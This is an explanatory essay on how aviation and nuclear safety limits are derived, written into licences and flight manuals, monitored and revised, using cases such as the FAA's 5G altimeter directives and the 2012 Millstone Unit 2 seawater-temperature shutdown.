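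The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, 2024 guidance on assessing the safety of aircraft systems, sets the target for the calculation at an average probability of catastrophic failure of about one in a billion per flight hour, or less. It also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophic one.

Let h be the hourly rate of the hidden failure, a the hourly rate of the second failure, and T the number of flight hours between checks. Just after a check, the backup valve is working. After t hours, the chance that it has failed is about h × t, as long as this is a small number. The chance grows steadily from zero to h × T, so its average over the interval is h × T / 2. The second failure occurs at rate a, and it is catastrophic only if the hidden failure is already there. The average rate of the combined failure is therefore about

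a × h × T / 2.

With a = 0.00001 and h = 0.000001, a × h is one in a hundred billion, so the combined rate stays within the target of one in a billion if T is at most 200 hours. If nobody checked the valve during an aircraft's 60,000-hour life, the average rate would be 300 times the target.

The limit depends on how the risk is calculated. One appendix of the guidance averages the risk over the flights between checks, which gives the formula above. A worked example in another appendix uses the chance that the hidden failure has occurred by the end of the interval, h × T, which would give a limit of 100 hours. Both limits are approximate. The FAA acknowledges that component failure data are rarely precise, and it can accept a result up to three times the target as still "on the order of" one in a billion.

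Perhaps for this reason, the FAA also caps each part of the calculation when two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe and one can stay hidden for more than one flight. The chance of the hidden failure, h × T, should not exceed 1 in 1,000, which in the example allows up to 1,000 hours between checks. The second failure should be no more frequent than about one in 100,000 hours, which is the rate in the example. If the second failure were ten times rarer, the formula would permit 2,000 hours between checks, but the cap on h × T would keep the interval at 1,000. This seems sensible, because once the backup has failed, the aircraft's safety depends entirely on the second failure being as rare as estimated, and that estimate could be wrong.

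The FAA describes periodic checks for hidden failures as "undesirable" where practical and reliable monitoring could reveal the failure instead. A manufacturer should first try to add a warning, then an automatic self-test or a quick check by the pilots, and only then rely on scheduled maintenance at long intervals.

### Making the interval mandatory

The 200 hours are only a result in the manufacturer's safety assessment. An airline has to obey them once they become a certification maintenance requirement, a scheduled task that the FAA approves as a condition of the aircraft's design approval. A draft revision of FAA's *Certification Maintenance Requirements*, which the agency released for public comment, describes the process, but the 2011 edition remains active.

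The manufacturer lists the check as a candidate, giving the task, the longest allowable interval, the failure to look for and the accident that the check helps prevent. It then proposes what to do with each candidate, sometimes with advice from a committee that includes airlines. For some candidates, it can rely on a task in the ordinary maintenance programme that has the same purpose and an equal or shorter interval. Where two failures together would be catastrophic and one is hidden, as with the valves, the task should become a certification maintenance requirement under the draft.

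Once the FAA approves the requirement, it goes into the Airworthiness Limitations Section of the maintenance instructions. The guidance is not legally binding, but section 25.1309(e), the regulation behind it, requires manufacturers to establish these tasks where necessary and put them in the Airworthiness Limitations Section. Any later change to the task or its interval counts as a change to the aircraft's design.

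According to the draft, repeated clean checks may not justify a longer interval between checks. In the stuck valve example, 1,000 clean checks in a row can barely distinguish a valve that fails at the assumed rate from one that fails five times as often. At the assumed rate, a check every 200 hours finds a failure about once in 5,000 checks, so there is an 82% chance that 1,000 checks in a row will all be clean. If the valve failed five times as often, the chance would still be 37%, but the safe interval would be only 40 hours.

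To lengthen the interval, the manufacturer generally needs data from the worldwide fleet showing that its original failure rates were too pessimistic, and it has to redo the calculation. If the FAA finds that the interval must be shorter to correct an unsafe condition, it issues a legally binding order called an airworthiness directive. The requirement can also include a small extension for unexpected situations, such as a percentage of the interval, which an airline may use for one aircraft if the local authority agrees. Airlines are not supposed to use these extensions repeatedly in place of planning.

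### Assumptions that resist a number

The 200-hour interval is based on the assumption that the mechanic who checks the valve will notice if it is stuck. If mechanics miss the fault at one check in ten, the average time it stays hidden rises from 100 hours to about 122, which puts the combined failure rate about 22% over the target. The one-in-ten rate is a guess, and the FAA does not currently consider it feasible to assign probabilities to errors by crews or maintenance staff.

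It uses a series of judgements instead. The manufacturer has to verify that the system gives the warning people are supposed to act on, that they will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to respond correctly in time. Engineers, pilots, maintenance staff and human factors specialists contribute as appropriate, and complex cases may need a simulator or flight test. A pilot's task must not demand exceptional skill or strength. If the people involved cannot do what the assessment requires, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system.

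If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may treat the crew's action as successful, which in effect sets the human error rate in the calculation to zero. This is a much stronger assumption than that the crew can probably do it. The 737 MAX crews faced a situation that Boeing's simulator test had not reproduced. The FAA does ask manufacturers to consider what happens if a crew fails to respond as expected, but the answer depends on somebody imagining the right situation.

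British nuclear rules deal with competence mainly through things an inspector can count or look up. ONR expects the operating rules to cover staffing levels and any specific qualifications and experience that the safety case relies on. For the most important rules, ONR wants the person responsible for compliance to be "duly authorised", meaning formally appointed by the licensee. It also expects control room operators to be trained in the limits of their equipment and the relevant parts of the safety case.

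These are proxies, like the coolant temperature, but nobody has a table that converts a training record into the probability that a crew will respond correctly on a night shift. A crew can comply with every such rule and still misunderstand an alarm.

The IAEA also recommends a condition without a numerical limit. If operators do not understand the state of the plant, or cannot tell whether it is within its limits, they should bring it to a safe state without delay.

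## Attaching limits to licences, certificates and flight manuals

A number in a safety analysis becomes binding only when a legal document refers to it. The Millstone Unit 2 nuclear reactor draws its cooling water from Long Island Sound, and the limit on the water's temperature is 75°F (24°C). The company that runs the reactor must obey this limit because it is in the technical specifications, which are part of the operating licence. In aviation, more steps connect the safety argument to the operator, because the manufacturer makes the argument and other people fly the aircraft.

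### The nuclear licence

*Millstone Power Station Unit 2* (2012), an NRC licence amendment, makes the technical specifications binding in two sentences. The first incorporates the specifications in Appendix A, "as revised through Amendment No. 311", into the licence, which fixes the version that applies. The second creates the duty to follow them: "The licensee shall operate the facility in accordance with the Technical Specifications." With each amendment, the NRC issues replacement pages that carry the amendment number and mark the changes with lines in the margin. This leaves little room for argument about which limit applied on a given day.

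The body of the licence sets the maximum power at 2,700 megawatts of heat. For reactor fuel, the licence refers to the limits on storage and quantity "as described in the Final Safety Analysis Report", which makes that part of the report binding without copying it into the licence.

An applicant has to submit a summary of the reasons for its technical specifications, known as the bases, but under the Code of Federal Regulations the summary does not become part of the specifications. Suppose the analysts chose the 75°F limit assuming the heat exchangers were clean. If the exchangers become clogged and no other specification covers them, the company can keep the water at 74°F and meet the specifications while operating under conditions the analysis did not cover.

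The licence is also subject to NRC rules and orders "now or hereafter in effect". eCFR's *Specific terms and conditions of licenses* contains a similar clause for plants licensed under the newer Part 53. The NRC can therefore tighten a limit that proves too loose, even after it has licensed the plant.

All these duties fall on one company, the licensee, which both submits the safety analysis and runs the control room. The company responsible for the calculation can therefore reduce power itself when an assumption fails.

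### From the type certificate to the pilot

An aircraft manufacturer applies to the FAA for a type certificate, which approves a design. Under section 21.21 of the aviation regulations (eCFR), the applicant usually submits the design with test reports and calculations showing that it meets the safety standards. The FAA must also find that nothing about the aircraft makes it unsafe for its category. The pilots at the airline that buys the aircraft have probably never seen the calculations. Suppliers of railway signalling and medical devices also depend on customers to keep the suppliers' assumptions true, but US aviation law binds the customer unusually directly.

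First, section 21.41 treats the operating limitations as part of the type certificate, along with the design. Scheduled maintenance limits, such as the 200-hour valve check, are part of the design, so the certificate includes them too.

The second step is the flight manual. Section 25.1583 (Code of Federal Regulations, *Operating limitations*, 2014) covers the limits that a large aeroplane's manual must state, beginning with airspeed. Section 25.1581 requires the manufacturer to separate the approved parts of the manual from the unapproved parts and mark the difference clearly, which lets a pilot tell a limit from the manufacturer's advice.

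The third step legally requires whoever operates the aircraft to follow the limits. Under section 91.9 (eCFR), "no person may operate a civil aircraft without complying with the operating limitations" in the approved manual, markings and placards. An aircraft that needs a flight manual must carry a current approved copy.

Suppose a manufacturer's tests and calculations show that the wing flaps are safe to extend at up to 200 knots. That speed becomes an operating limitation under the type certificate and appears in the flight manual. Years later, the aircraft's third owner hires a pilot who extends the flaps at 215 knots. The pilot has broken section 91.9, even though neither the pilot nor the owner signed an agreement with the manufacturer. The duty applies to whoever operates the aircraft, so it continues after any sale or lease.

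Some approvals depend even more explicitly on operating limits. The FAA can certify an aircraft for special purposes such as crop spraying without applying every ordinary standard. The applicant must still show that the aircraft has no unsafe feature when operated within the limits set for that purpose. The applicant's claim has the same form as the conditional claim in a safety case.

Manufacturers can also obtain provisional certificates before they finish testing. If an applicant for a Class I provisional certificate has not yet established a limit, such as one on weight or speed, it can set suitable operating restrictions instead. These restrictions make up for the missing evidence only temporarily, because the certificate expires after 24 months.

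### Exceptions for emergencies

Section 91.9 contains one exception, for helicopters. A helicopter that loses engine power at certain combinations of low height and low speed may be unable to land safely, so the manufacturer marks these combinations as a prohibited range. A pilot using a heliport built over water may pass through the range briefly during take-off or landing. To replace the protection this removes, the helicopter must have floats or similar equipment and be able to come down safely on the water.

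Nobody can write conditions like these for an unforeseen emergency. In an in-flight emergency requiring immediate action, section 91.3 therefore lets the pilot in command deviate from any rule in that part of the regulations, including section 91.9, "to the extent required to meet that emergency". The pilot must send the FAA a written report if it asks for one.

The NRC's rules once allowed nuclear operators no departure from a licence condition or technical specification under any circumstances. When the NRC (1982) proposed an exception, it explained that licensees were understandably reluctant to break their licences even to deal with an emergency.

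Its example came from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The reactor had accumulators, tanks that use pressurised nitrogen to push water into the core when the pressure there falls. During the accident, operators needed to isolate these tanks to keep nitrogen out of the core while the cooling system was still at substantial pressure. The technical specifications prohibited this because nobody had foreseen the need during licensing.

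Technical specifications are based on the accidents that analysts considered, but an emergency may involve one they missed, or several failures at once. The safety case then no longer supports the claim that staying within the limit is the safest thing to do. The NRC was also concerned that a routine equipment test might fall due during an emergency, distracting the crew or disabling equipment they needed.

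The final rule appeared on 1 April 1983. The version for Part 53 plants, in eCFR, keeps the rule's main tests. The action must be reasonable and immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and no permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection can be immediately apparent. If a crew can relieve pressure through either of two valves, and the specifications forbid opening one, the crew has to use the other. The NRC did not intend the exception for problems that leave time to amend the licence, such as cooling water that warms slowly over a hot summer.

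A review group that studied the lessons of Three Mile Island recommended that the most senior NRC employee available should agree to any departure. The NRC rejected this because it would shift the burden of safety from the licensee to the regulator, and because its staff on site might not be qualified to judge. It proposed instead that a licensed senior operator should have to agree. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky supported this because he understood that ordinary reactor operators were not trained or tested on the reasons for the technical specifications.

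In *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a proposed clarification, the NRC explained that a senior operator is the lowest-ranking person who may approve a departure. If more senior managers are available, the decision passes to them, and they need neither a senior operator's licence nor the agreement of anyone who has one. An industry template had required that agreement, and the NRC accepted the template as one way to comply. The template seems safer, because a manager can outrank the senior operator but know less about why the limit exists.

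The NRC acknowledged that its 1982 proposal gave little guidance on which situations qualified and no standard for deciding when to punish a licensee. It promised to take enforcement action only if the licensee had acted unreasonably in the circumstances. Some vagueness is probably unavoidable, because a list of permitted departures would again cover only the emergencies that somebody had thought of.

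A second exception in Part 53 lets a licensee depart from its licence in a national security emergency established by Congress or the President. The departure must be immediately needed to meet national security objectives that no permitted action would meet. It need not serve the safety of the plant, so nothing in the safety case would justify it.

### Adding a limit to aircraft already in service

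When an assumption about an aircraft fails in service, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive if it finds that an unsafe condition exists or is likely to develop in aircraft of that type. If the remedy is a new operating limit, the directive gives the exact wording and requires operators to add it to the limitations section of the flight manual by a set date. Section 91.9, which requires every pilot to comply with the manual's limits, then applies to the new limit as well.

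Adding a limit to a flight manual takes little work. One directive applied to 6,834 US aircraft, and the FAA estimated that revising the manual would take one hour of labour, costing $85, per aircraft. Operators may add the text electronically, write it in with a pen or insert a copy of the directive, as long as the wording is identical. Airlines must tell their pilots about changes to the manual. An operator that has another way to remove the danger can ask the FAA to approve it as an alternative method of compliance.

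The $85 covers only the paperwork, and leaves out the diverted and cancelled flights that may follow.

### Radio altimeters and 5G

That directive, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Transport and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2021), dealt with a change outside the aircraft. A radio altimeter measures height by sending a signal to the ground and detecting the faint reflection. In low visibility, automatic landing systems use this height to decide when to raise the nose and reduce power. The altimeters work at 4.2 to 4.4 gigahertz, and manufacturers designed them when the frequencies below this band were much quieter.

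In March 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the US radio spectrum, opened the frequencies from 3.7 to 3.98 gigahertz to 5G and similar services. This left a gap of 220 megahertz between those services and the band used by aircraft radio altimeters, but an altimeter that cannot reject strong signals from outside its own band may lose its reading or give a false one. A false height just before touchdown could cause a crash before the pilot noticed anything wrong. In October 2020 RTCA, an aviation standards organisation, reported a "major risk" of harmful interference. The FAA compared this finding with analyses from aircraft and altimeter manufacturers and found that they agreed.

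The FAA issued its directive in December 2021 without asking for comments first. Operators had until 4 January 2022 to revise their manuals, a day before the FAA expected the new transmissions to begin. The new text prohibited certain operations that need a radio altimeter, mainly landings in low visibility, wherever an official notice to pilots reported 5G interference. Because the notices named the airports, the FAA could add or remove an airport without making operators revise thousands of manuals again.

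Wireless companies kept their transmissions below the authorised levels for about a year and a half. Meanwhile, the FAA approved alternatives for many aircraft, using data on transmitter locations to list each month the runways where those aircraft could land safely.

The FAA abandoned this system in its *Airworthiness Directives; Transport and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2023). It expected 5G signals to cover most of the contiguous United States and 19 more companies to start transmitting after June 2023. It had no agreement with those companies to share their transmitter locations, so it could not keep the lists accurate. The new directive therefore made the restriction depend on the aircraft's equipment instead of the airport. The restriction did not apply to aircraft whose altimeters could tolerate the interference, including those that needed a filter or a new altimeter to do so.

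| From | Aircraft | Requirement in the contiguous United States |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | All large and commuter aeroplanes with radio altimeters | No listed operations where a notice reports 5G interference, unless the FAA has approved an alternative |
| After 30 June 2023 | Those without tolerant altimeters | No listed low-visibility landings at any airport |
| 1 February 2024 | US airline aircraft without tolerant altimeters | No airline flights |
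| 30 December 2030 | US airline aircraft and larger aircraft of foreign airlines, if they have radio altimeters | Altimeters must meet a new, stricter standard |
| 31 October 2034 | Other aircraft with radio altimeters | The same standard |

The ban on airline flights from 2024 addressed the risk of false collision warnings, as well as bad landings. False height readings can trigger these warnings, and pilots who hear enough of them may stop trusting them. The FAA judged that this risk would gradually become unacceptable across the airlines. Many airlines asked for more time, but the FAA kept its dates. It expected only about 164 airline aircraft to miss the 2024 deadline, all with old altimeters that manufacturers no longer supported.

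The case for restricting flights depended mainly on analysis of how altimeters would behave near 5G transmitters. Evidence from flights was limited. The FAA had more than 420 reports of altimeter problems near known transmitters. After it set aside those with another explanation or too little data, there were about 100 in which it could not rule out interference. It had collected no comparable reports before the transmitters were switched on, so the reports cannot show whether problems had become more common.

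Several commenters objected to putting the restriction in the flight manual. Air Wisconsin Airlines and the regional jet manufacturer MHI RJ argued that restrictions unrelated to a specific aircraft did not belong in the limitations section. Gulfstream wanted the FAA to use authorisations issued to each operator. The FAA answered that section 91.9 makes the manual's limitations binding and that the agency routinely changes them through directives. That is a good legal reason, although the commenters were right that the danger came from transmitters on the ground.

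The FAA has no power over those transmitters, and the companies that run them hold no aviation certificate. It lifted the restrictions for tolerant aircraft on the assumption that wireless companies would keep their signals within agreed levels, but AT&T, T-Mobile, UScellular and Verizon had promised to do so only until 1 January 2028. When commenters asked what would happen if the companies changed their minds, the FAA replied that the FCC could enforce the agreements. CTIA, the wireless industry's association, thought the voluntary approach had worked so far.

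The directive also did not cover every aircraft that used the runways. Under international rules, the country where an aircraft is registered is responsible for its airworthiness, so FAA directives apply only to US-registered aircraft. A foreign-registered aircraft of the same type could approach the same runway in fog without being bound by the directive. Airlines for America, which represents US airlines, complained that different standards for foreign operators did not put safety first.

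FAA's *Requirements for Interference-Tolerant Radio Altimeter Systems* (2026) closes much of this gap by writing the altimeter standard into the operating rules, including those for foreign airlines. The FAA published the rule on 31 July 2026, according to AEA's *Requirements for Interference-Tolerant Radio Altimeter Systems*. The rule responds to an FCC decision to open more frequencies, which are even closer to the altimeters' own band than the earlier ones. Its first deadline falls one day before the FCC allows the new transmissions.

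Some operators that already fitted tolerant altimeters will have to upgrade again, because the earlier standard covered only the lower frequencies. The 2023 directive was still in force when the FAA signed the new rule, and the FAA may replace it with a directive restricting any aircraft that still lacks the newer equipment after 2030. The agency can let an operator keep flying with an old altimeter after the deadline, under suitable limitations, but it does not expect to do so routinely.

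### The 737 MAX flight manual directive

The 5G directives required pilots to avoid certain landings, which a crew can plan for before take-off. The directive that followed the first 737 MAX crash required pilots to respond correctly to a confusing failure within seconds or minutes, which is much harder.

The first crash, on 29 October 2018, cast doubt on Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive that gave operators three days to revise the flight manual. The new text included an instruction to switch off the electric trim and a description of the warnings a faulty sensor could produce.

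In effect, the directive turned Boeing's assumption into an instruction. It gave pilots information they had lacked, which made the right response more likely. But the aircraft still reacted to a faulty sensor in the same way, and the crew still had to diagnose the problem. The second crash was on 10 March 2019, and the FAA grounded the aircraft three days later.

When the FAA allowed the 737 MAX to return to service in November 2020, it required new flight control software, new flight manual procedures and pilot training that included time in a simulator. The new software compares two sensors instead of relying on one. It acts only once for each event, and pilots can overcome its effect by pulling on the control column. Safety still depends on the crew, but a single faulty sensor should no longer put them in the same situation.

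One crash after a manual change does not prove that manual changes are ineffective, since nobody can count the accidents they prevent. But the 2018 directive required more of pilots than a speed limit does, because they had to recover from a condition the aircraft had created rather than avoid one they could see on an instrument.

### Five minutes of engine anti-ice

Even a much simpler task can be a problem if people have to remember it. Airliners have engine anti-ice systems that use hot air from the engines to keep ice off the inlets. On the 737 MAX, running this system for more than five minutes in dry air could, in some conditions, overheat the engine inlets. An inlet could then break apart, and pieces might hit the aircraft. So in August 2023 the FAA issued a directive that added a limit on the system's use to the flight manual.

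The five-minute limit is definite, measurable and easy for any pilot to understand. But a crew switches the system on because of ice, and must remember to switch it off after leaving the cloud, perhaps while descending towards a busy airport. In January 2024, Boeing was seeking an exemption that would let the FAA certify a smaller version of the aircraft before the inlets were fixed. The Allied Pilots Association, which represents pilots at American Airlines, objected that month to relying on human memory. Boeing withdrew the request later in January.

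The FAA's directive treated the manual limit as an interim measure while Boeing developed a modification. This is reasonable if the modification arrives soon, because the alternatives were to leave the aircraft unrestricted or to ground them, but it becomes less convincing with time. Suppose crews forget the limit once in 1,000 uses, which would be a good record for any one pilot. If a fleet uses the system 500 times a day, a crew exceeds the limit every two days on average. Few of those cases may involve the conditions that cause overheating, but the opportunities for it add up until the aircraft are modified.

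### Conditions for a single licence

Technical specifications and flight manuals follow standard formats, but a regulator sometimes needs a condition for only one design or operator. Under section 21.16, the FAA writes special conditions for a new aircraft with an unusual feature that existing standards do not cover. These conditions must provide safety equivalent to that of the existing standards. The Millstone Unit 2 licence has an appendix of additional conditions, each with an implementation date. Two require the company to revise its safety analysis report as described in its applications from 1997 and 1998. The NRC removed a third condition in 2012 because the company had met it.

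A regulator can turn an applicant's own statements into conditions by referring to the application in the licence. The FAA does this widely in US commercial launch licences. An applicant describes, for example, its safety procedures, its facilities and how its teams will communicate during the countdown. Once it has a licence, it must keep those statements accurate, and it needs the FAA's approval before making a change that matters for public safety.

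In September 2024 the FAA proposed civil penalties of $633,009 against SpaceX over two launches the year before. SpaceX had asked in May 2023 to change its communications plan so that it could use a new control room and drop a readiness poll held two hours before lift-off. It launched in June with the new room and without the poll, before the FAA had approved either change, and the FAA proposed $175,000 for each change. The other $283,009 was for a launch in July that used a new propellant facility the FAA had not yet approved. SpaceX publicly disputed the penalties.

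As with the early fuel moves at Millstone Unit 1, the alleged violation was making a change without completing the required process. The FAA did not need to show that the new control room was less safe than the old one.

Such conditions fit the operation closely because the people who know it best write them. They can also bind the operator to details that hardly matter, as the 1968 nuclear rule did by making whole safety analysis reports binding. They also give companies a reason to write vaguely. A company that promises "readiness polls as appropriate" keeps more freedom than one that promises a poll two hours before lift-off, so the regulator has to insist on specific statements before it grants the licence.

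## Checking compliance, responding to a breach and changing a limit

A limit in a licence needs checks that the plant stays within it and a planned response if it does not. US technical specifications put the checks and the response next to the limit. A surveillance requirement is a scheduled test or reading that shows whether the plant meets the limit. An action statement sets out the response if it does not, with a deadline called a completion time.

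### Surveillance

The right interval between checks depends on how fast a quantity can change and how close it is to the limit. Under NRC's *Issuance of Amendment Relating to the Technical Specifications* (1998), operators at Millstone Unit 2 had to check the seawater temperature every 24 hours, or every six hours once it passed 70°F, five degrees below the limit. ONR prefers continuous monitoring where it is reasonably practicable. Operators can work out some quantities, such as the gas pressure inside fuel rods, only afterwards, and the safety case then has to justify that approach.

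The interval between checks also determines how long a breach can go unnoticed. With quarterly audits, that can be almost three months. At a nuclear fuel plant in Lynchburg, Virginia, workers kept uranium samples in containers called bread pans, and a limit on the pans' volume helped to prevent a chain reaction. In July 2012 an engineer doing a quarterly audit found that the pans in use were too big, according to NRC's *Event Notification Report for August 13, 2012*. The amount of uranium in them was still within a separate limit. The company withdrew its report of the event in August, after a new calculation showed that it had stayed within the criticality limit in its licence.

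Emergency equipment has to be tested for the functions the safety case relies on. NRC's *Millstone Power Station* (2012), an inspection report, describes a ventilation fan at Millstone Unit 3 that should start automatically when the control building is sealed off in an accident. On 19 June 2012, after a repair to the fan's electrical breaker, an operator switched the fan on and off and returned it to service. Two days later the system failed a routine surveillance test because some contacts in the breaker were wrongly installed and the fan would not have started automatically. The company's analysis concluded that the operator should have spotted the problem, but the inspectors disagreed because the work order required the operator only to check that the fan ran, which the operator had done.

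The specification gave the plant seven days to fix the fan or begin shutting down. Operators counted from 19 June, when they had put the faulty fan back into service, not from the day they found the fault.

### Action statements and completion times

A US licensee can exceed a limiting condition without violating its licence. It still complies with the specification if it completes the prescribed action in time. ONR similarly describes the British version as a temporary and controlled departure from a limit.

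Its example is a reactor with four emergency feed pumps, all of which must normally be available. The specification might let the plant run with three available for 24 hours, perhaps at reduced power or with extra checks on other systems, so that staff can maintain the fourth. It might also let the plant run with only two available for a shorter time. If staff can't restore the pumps in time, they have to begin a controlled shutdown.

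An immediate shutdown has risks of its own. It changes temperatures and pressures throughout the plant and gives the operators more to do. The fuel also keeps producing heat after shutdown. If the normal water supply fails, the emergency feed pumps have to help remove that heat, so a plant that shuts down because too few of these pumps are working may need the remaining ones.

Let S be the chance that a shutdown and restart leads to a serious accident, and r the extra chance of one for each hour that the plant keeps running with a pump missing. The added risk from running equals the risk from shutting down and restarting after S / r hours. Suppose, using invented numbers, that S is one in a million. If running with three pumps adds one in 50 million per hour, the break-even point is 50 hours. If running with two adds one in 5 million per hour, it is five hours. This is why the deadline shortens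 so quickly as more equipment becomes unavailable. A repair that usually takes ten hours would be worth attempting without shutting down if three pumps were available, but not if only two were.

The completion time should be shorter than the break-even point because repairs can fail. If a plant keeps operating for 50 hours while waiting for a repair and then has to shut down anyway, it has taken both the risk of continued operation and the risk of shutting down.

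Operators can come close to missing a repair deadline. According to The Day's *Millstone maintenance completed in time to avoid shutdown*, Millstone Unit 3 once came within an hour of a mandatory shutdown before staff finished work on 12 pressure transmitters whose seals had not been replaced on schedule.

Action statements also have to be clear to a crew under pressure. ONR wants phrases such as "seek expert advice" to be plainly defined, and wants operators to have an expert they can ask when the specifications don't fit the situation.

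### Millstone Unit 2

Millstone Unit 2 uses water from Long Island Sound to carry heat away from safety equipment, including the emergency diesel generators. If the Sound gets too warm, operators can't fix the problem as they could a broken pump. According to The Day's *Cooling Millstone*, the 75°F limit on the water's temperature dates from the plant's original design specifications and at first seemed comfortably above the Sound's normal temperatures.

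In August 2012, Josephine Ambrosini, the NRC's senior inspector at the site, looked up the accident analysis in the plant's safety analysis report. She told a colleague that it assumed water at 77°F (25°C) (Ambrosini, 2012, *UHS basis info*), so the 75°F limit was two degrees stricter than that assumption. However, she pointed out that engineers still had to check other equipment, such as heat exchangers with some tubes plugged, which might cope with 75°F but not 77°F.

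The NRC put the limit into the technical specifications in 1990 and required operators to check it using the average temperature at the plant's intake structure. In 1996 the company reported that the intake structure had only one thermometer, so nobody could have done the check as written during those six years. In 1998 the NRC removed the word "average", and the company committed to using the highest valid reading from several locations, which the NRC considered more conservative.

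Tides also affect the water temperature. Northeast Nuclear Energy Company's *Response to a Request for Modification of a Technical Specification Amendment Request* (2000) proposed letting the plant run for up to 12 hours with the water between 75°F and 77°F before the company had to act, in case the tide brought cooler water. At the NRC's request, the proposed change was to expire that October.

By 2012 the specification was more flexible. Ambrosini (2012), in *Millstone U2 Ultimate Heat Sink Temperature Potential Licensing Actions*, explains that when the water was above 75°F, operators had to check every hour that its average temperature over the past 24 hours was no higher than 75°F. They had to shut down if this average went over 75°F or if the water passed 77°F at any time. Water that spent 12 hours at 76.5°F and 12 hours at 73°F would average 74.75°F and comply. The separate 77°F maximum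 kept the plant within its accident analysis.

#### Averaging the thermometers

In the summer of 2012 the Sound was about 1.7°F warmer than usual. In July Dominion, which by then owned the plant, asked to go back to averaging its thermometers. On 10 August it expected to exceed the limit at about 5 p.m., and the NRC issued an emergency amendment the same day. The amendment left the limits of 75°F and 77°F unchanged but let operators average several thermometers, normally three, when the water was evenly mixed. When it might not be, for example while they were flushing the condenser backwards, they still had to use the highest reading.

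Averaging reduces random error because some thermometers read too high while others read too low. Suppose each reading has a typical random error of σ, and the errors are independent. The variance, or mean squared error, of one reading is σ², and variances of independent errors add, so the sum of n readings has a variance of nσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The typical error is the square root of this,

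σ / √n.

If three thermometers each have a typical error of 0.5°F, their average has a typical error of about 0.29°F. The highest of the three readings tends to be too high, by about 0.42°F on average if the errors follow a bell curve. The old method of using the highest reading therefore included a hidden safety margin, which the amendment removed.

Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the thermometers share. If a technician calibrates all three against a standard that is half a degree out, their average will also be half a degree out. Averaging also doesn't help if one pipe really is carrying warmer water, which is why the NRC kept the old method for unevenly mixed water.

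Ambrosini reported that Dominion hoped to gain 0.3 to 0.6°F. On the morning of 10 August, the 24-hour figure was 74.25°F by the old method and 73.97°F by the new one. Dominion had also kept to its own limit of 74.5°F to allow for inaccurate instruments. It raised this to 74.9°F after the amendment and further work by its engineers. Averaging three readings would cut an error of 0.5°F only to about 0.29°F, so the rest of the increase presumably came from the engineers' closer look at the instruments.

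#### The shutdown

The extra margin lasted a day, until the plant passed 74.9°F at 9:30 pm on 11 August (Ambrosini, 2012, *Millstone Unit 2 UHS*). The plant then had six hours to reach hot standby, in which the reactor has stopped generating power but is still hot, and another 30 hours to reach cold shutdown.

Operators began reducing power at 12:44 am. Just before 3 am the average water temperature fell below the limit, so they stopped the reduction at about 65% power. It rose above the limit again at 8:30 am by Ambrosini's account and at 9:43 am by the NRC's official notice. This time Dominion decided to continue the shutdown even if the water cooled. The plant reached hot standby at 1:46 pm.

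Returning within the limit had cancelled the first deadline, and the second breach started a new six-hour one. A plant that kept crossing its limit could start and abandon several shutdowns, putting its equipment and crew through repeated power changes without reaching a safer state. Dominion's reason for continuing was to avoid "cycling the organization".

The shutdown reduced the plant's need for cold water, because a stopped reactor produces far less heat, but it did not change the temperature of the sea. The limit does not apply in cold shutdown.

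Dominion considered two rules for restarting. The cautious one was to wait until at least 10 September. Dominion favoured the other, which was to wait for three days in a row averaging 73°F or less and a ten-day forecast of no significant warming, as Ambrosini and Kim (2012) explain in *Millstone UHS Current Status*. Either rule would have kept the plant from restarting at 74.8°F and shutting down again the next afternoon. Unit 2 was back at full power on 25 August, with the water at about 72°F, according to The Day's *Millstone's Unit 2 back in operation*.

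#### From 75°F to 80°F

Dominion applied in May 2013 for a limit of 80°F (27°C), with a 48-page analysis for Unit 2 (The Day's *Millstone seeks permission to cool with warmer water*). The NRC approved the new limit in April 2014 after reviewing the equipment that needs cooling, including whether the diesel generators could still get rid of their heat for up to 30 days after a severe accident (The Day's *Millstone 2 may now use warmer cooling water*). The shutdown deadlines stayed the same.

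In August 2012 Dominion's spokesman said that water at 77°F or more would not cool the Millstone plant enough to keep it within its margin of safety (Benson, in *Emergency amendment will help keep Millstone out of hot water*). Less than two years later 80°F was acceptable, although the only change to the plant was more sensitive thermometers. The old limit was the highest temperature engineers had analysed, and the plant could cope with more.

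Part of the explanation is that more water can make up for warmer water. CT Mirror, a Connecticut news site, reported that the approval relied on increasing the flow by 20%, which the plant could already do, to keep equipment rooms at the same temperature as before. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who follows the nuclear industry, preferred this to letting the equipment run hotter.

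The neighbouring reactor made the same change, and the extra degrees used up some of the spare capacity in its cooling equipment. NRC's *Millstone Power Station, Unit No. 3* (2014) reviews that equipment item by item. The ventilation units that cool one set of electrical controls had 129 gallons of water a minute available. The flow they needed rose from 75 to 122 gallons a minute, so the spare flow fell from 54 gallons a minute to seven.

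The emergency diesel generators are a less straightforward case. Their manufacturer's data sheet gave a flow of 1,900 gallons a minute, more than the 1,713 that Dominion calculated was available. Dominion found that the earlier analysis had overestimated how much dirt builds up in the coolers, so 1,444 would be enough even at 80°F. The NRC accepted this and may well be right, but the higher limit now depends more heavily on the coolers staying reasonably clean.

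#### Did the limit give way?

There is some evidence that it did. The emergency amendment came on the day that the plant expected to exceed its limit, and it reversed a method that the NRC had chosen in 1998 as the more conservative one. The public had no chance to comment beforehand. The NRC can skip prior public comment if delay would force a shutdown and the change involves no significant hazard, but not if the licensee caused the emergency by applying late. Dominion said that it could not reasonably have applied earlier, and the NRC agreed.

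That is hard to accept entirely, because the Sound had warmed by about 2.8°F since the plant opened in 1975, according to CT Mirror, and the plant's previous owner had already asked for relief from the same limit in 2000. Ambrosini had no technical objection to Dominion's approach but thought the company should "probably" have acted long before.

Still, the system seems to have upheld the limit. The averaging was statistically sound and gained the plant only a few tenths of a degree. When the water passed the limit anyway, the plant shut down for 12 days and its owner had to buy replacement electricity. Dominion had also considered asking the NRC to temporarily not enforce the limit. Ambrosini doubted that this would be simple without a finished analysis showing that warmer water was safe, and described the NRC's reactor licensing office as "less than enthusiastic" about a waiver that might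 last 60 days. The limit changed only after that analysis was finished.

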